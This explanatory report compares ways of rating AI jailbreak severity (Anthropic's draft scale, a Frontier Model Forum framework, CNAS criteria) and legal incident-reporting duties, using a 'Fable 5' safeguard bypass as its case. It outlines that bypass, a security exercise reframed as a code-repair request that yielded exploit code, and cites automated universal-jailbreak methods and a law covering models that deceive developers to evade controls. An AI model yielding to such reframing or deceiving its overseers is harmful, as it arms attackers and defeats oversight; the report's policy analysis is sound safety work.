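Anthropic illustrates the effect with Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in very widely used logging software. If someone had jailbroken a model to find Log4Shell before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. Jailbreaking a present-day model to find it adds no capability, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

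The draft separates skill in hacking from skill in using language models. A jailbreak that produces many attacks, only some of which work, scores lower on capability gain because the attacker needs expert judgement to choose among them. One that takes great skill in prompting scores lower on ease of weaponisation, even if the resulting attack would impress an expert.

Assessors can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. They might raise it if a narrow technique had revealed one very dangerous flaw in widely used software, if the developer had no quick way to stop the technique, or if the technique became much worse when combined with another unfixed weakness. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

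### Scoring the Fable 5 bypass

The published facts about the bypass that Amazon reported allow a rough score on each criterion.

| Criterion | Published facts | Likely score | Does it rest on Anthropic's own tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration code | Zero | Yes, entirely |
| Breadth | Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities and wrote demonstration code for one | Low | Partly, since Anthropic reviewed the report and found only one type of behaviour |
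| Ease of weaponisation | The technique was reportedly a plainly worded request, but it produced code for only one vulnerability | Medium or high | No, it rests mainly on press reports |
| Discoverability | Amazon's chief executive raised the bypass with officials two days after the launch, and the press later described it | High | No |

The plain wording comes from Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, which reports that the researchers got past the safeguards by presenting a security exercise as a request to repair code. Techzine agrees with Anthropic that the bypass was minor at most, but admits that it knows very little about the details. The third score is less certain because nobody has published how often the technique worked.

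Discoverability is hard to score because two of the draft's rules can conflict. Anthropic gives a technique zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and the maximum score if it is so easy to find that it might as well be public. Amazon's technique may have met both conditions on the day of the government's order. The higher score seems right, because one research team keeping quiet doesn't stop someone else from trying an obvious request.

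If the capability gain is zero, the bypass is rated CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. The officials said the workaround gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. If so, the capability gain would be at or near the maximum, the other scores would count, and the bypass could reach one of the highest levels. The two sides could therefore have agreed on three of the four criteria and still rated the bypass at opposite ends of the scale.

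The decisive score is the one that depends most on Anthropic. Anthropic's comparison covered only the output Amazon's researchers had already obtained, not what the same technique might achieve on harder tasks.

Anthropic described the bypass as reaching only routine defensive work inside the safety margin, but this does not fully fit its later list of forbidden uses. The list does treat finding vulnerabilities that other models can find as low-risk. But it puts developing exploits in the high-risk category, which Anthropic aims to block, and the demonstration code for one vulnerability seems to belong there. The code may have added no capability, since even Claude Haiku 4.5 could write it, but "safety margin" still seems too mild a term for a failure in that category.

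### Rival scales and criticism

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published its own framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* notes that it closely resembles Anthropic's draft, though the site could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write it. The framework scores capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery from zero to three each. The first two scores together measure severity, and the other two measure likelihood.

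The Forum defines the ends of each range more concretely than Anthropic's June outline. Scope is zero if a jailbreak works for only one specific action or target, and three if it works without redesign for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack. Ease of discovery is zero if finding the technique takes a very large amount of computing power or privileged access, and three if anyone can look it up. A capability gain of three means the jailbroken model performs about as well as it would with no safeguards. In the Fable 5 dispute, the officials were in effect alleging a capability gain of three, while Anthropic was claiming a gain of zero.

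Capability gain limits how high or low the final rating can be, so a jailbreak can't be rated high merely because it is easy to use. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak with a zero isn't necessarily harmless, and that developers should still deal with it under their normal policies. Version 1.0 is open for comment until 21 December, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then.

Both scales measure capability gain against whatever else is available. If one company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of other companies' models are rated less severe, because attackers could use that model instead. A developer's own releases can also lower the severity ratings of future jailbreaks of its models. In Anthropic's comparison, Fable 5 gained nothing over Opus 4.8 partly because Anthropic had already released Opus 4.8. Comparing against available alternatives is a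 sensible way to measure the harm one jailbreak adds, but a series of CJS-0 findings would not show that the overall danger was low.

The think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS) proposed a different set of criteria before Fable 5 returned. Its *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) recommends that the US government judge jailbreaks by universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Universality resembles breadth, unlocks covers how dangerous the resulting material is, and diffusion covers how many people could obtain or reproduce the technique. Depth, which has no direct counterpart in the industry's scales, distinguishes a jailbreak that works for a single answer from one that lasts through a conversation or a long task that an agent carries out by itself.

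A measure of depth would have helped describe AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5, which worked for single questions but not reliably for long attacks. On Anthropic's scale, an assessor would have to score that result partly under capability gain and partly under ease of weaponisation.

CNAS would also have two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, assess severity. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and match the government's response to the result. This would have addressed the main gap in the Fable 5 case, where the only detailed comparison came from the company under investigation. Resilient Cyber similarly objects to Anthropic's proposal, arguing that companies lose credibility when they maintain the scale for their own failures. It would prefer that an organisation such as OWASP maintain the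 scale, though its author has a stake in this because of his role in OWASP's rival system.

Resilient Cyber also objects that none of Anthropic's four criteria covers what the model can reach where it is deployed. A jailbreak of an agent that controls a company's servers can do far more damage than a jailbreak of a shop's customer assistant, even if both use the same technique. Resilient Cyber expects that individual organisations will have to adjust for this themselves, and that most won't, as happened with CVSS. The omission matters a good deal to an operator deciding whether to switch off an assistant, but it is less serious for Fable 5's safeguards, which are meant to stop people from using the model against outside targets.

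Discoverability scores can also become outdated quickly. According to CNAS, Anthropic reported in January 2026 that one set of defences had withstood 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak. In February AISI described an automated method that made such jailbreaks much easier to find, and in April it found one for GPT-5.5 within six hours. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. An assessor who gave a technique a low score because specialists took weeks to find it might have to revise that score when the next automated method appears.

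### When the law requires a report

A severity score helps a company decide what to fix, but it doesn't determine whether the company must tell a regulator or the people affected. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data breaches, which are accidental or deliberate security failures that lead to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it.

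Article 33 of the GDPR requires the organisation that decides why and how to use the data (the controller) to notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. A company that only handles the data on the controller's behalf must tell the controller without undue delay. Article 34 requires the controller to tell the affected people as well if the risk to them is high.

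The threshold is therefore much lower than under the AI laws, and it depends on what was leaked and who received it. If the shop's assistant showed one customer another's order for socks, the shop might reasonably decide the risk was negligible. If the GDPR applied to the operator of an open database of questions about suicide, the operator would almost certainly have to notify both the regulator and the users.

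Article 34 makes an exception for data that outsiders can't read, such as data the organisation has encrypted. Encryption alone may not be enough, since strangers got the encrypted reasoning in published logs decoded.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring notice to regulators only for high-risk breaches and extending the deadline to 96 hours. The amendment to the EU's AI rules that took effect in July 2026 did not make these changes.

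Those AI rules, in the AI Act, contain separate duties to report serious incidents. A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes one of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a violation of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as those that assess job applicants. Providers normally have 15 days to report an incident, but 10 if someone has died and 2 if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure. The July amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The reporting duty should have little practical effect before those dates.

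Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty under Article 55 to report serious incidents without undue delay. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. A leak of personal data might qualify as a violation of fundamental rights, but a jailbreak that hasn't yet led to harm would not.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, has a higher threshold. It requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

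- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk results in actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this results in death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

California's law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as the release of a biological weapon. It excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form, but only if the other source is not itself an AI model of this general type. Anthropic's idea of capability gain does count other AI models, so evidence that Kimi K2.7 could give the same dangerous answer would lower a jailbreak's CJS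 level but would not bring the answer within California's exclusion.

Many of the leaks in earlier sections trigger none of these duties. System prompts that contain only rules, a model's hidden dimension and most reasoning traces hold no personal data. When a user has a model infer someone's identity from public posts, the developer's security hasn't failed, although the user may be breaking data protection law. A developer doesn't have to report a jailbreak until it causes serious harm, unless it has promised to. It is less clear whether the duties apply when a model discloses memorised phone numbers. The disclosure may break other parts of the GDPR, but lawyers could dispute whether it is a breach of security when the model's behaviour results from its training.

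### Three leaks under each scheme

The schemes disagree partly because they measure different things. CVSS rates the damage a flaw could do, whereas the reporting laws mostly depend on damage that has already happened. Microsoft rated EchoLeak critical, but the GDPR required no notice if, as Microsoft said, the flaw affected no customers. The jailbreak scales measure what attackers gain over other tools, which is irrelevant to someone whose private email has leaked. The schemes disagree most over Fable 5. The US government imposed export controls because of a bypass that CVSS would rate at zero and that none of these laws required Anthropic to report.

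In the table, the entries for EchoLeak's CVSS scores and the companies' own ratings are published, and the rest follow from the rules above.

| Scheme | Travel planner's prompt, with its mapping key | EchoLeak | Fable 5 bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 3.1 | 5.3 or 7.5, depending on how serious the loss of the key is | 7.5 (US database) or 9.3 (Microsoft) | 0, because the AI system lost no data |
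| OWASP's AIVSS | Probably little extra weight, since the assistant can do little besides plan routes | Probably more weight, because Copilot could reach mail and files | Poor fit, since the project concentrates on flaws in agents |
| Companies' own ratings | Prompt leaks in general: medium at Alibaba and Baidu, no rating at four other platforms | Critical (Microsoft) | Minor (Anthropic) |
| Anthropic's draft scale | Out of scope | Out of scope | CJS-0 on Anthropic's tests, but possibly near CJS-4 on the officials' account |
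| Frontier Model Forum's draft | Out of scope | Out of scope | Capability gain of 0 on Anthropic's tests, or 3 on the officials' account |
| GDPR | No report, unless the prompt also contains personal data | No report if nobody used the flaw, but up to 72 hours to notify the regulator if it put people at risk | No report |
| EU AI Act | No report | No report without a serious incident | No report without serious harm |
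| California's SB 53 | No report | No report | No report without catastrophic harm |
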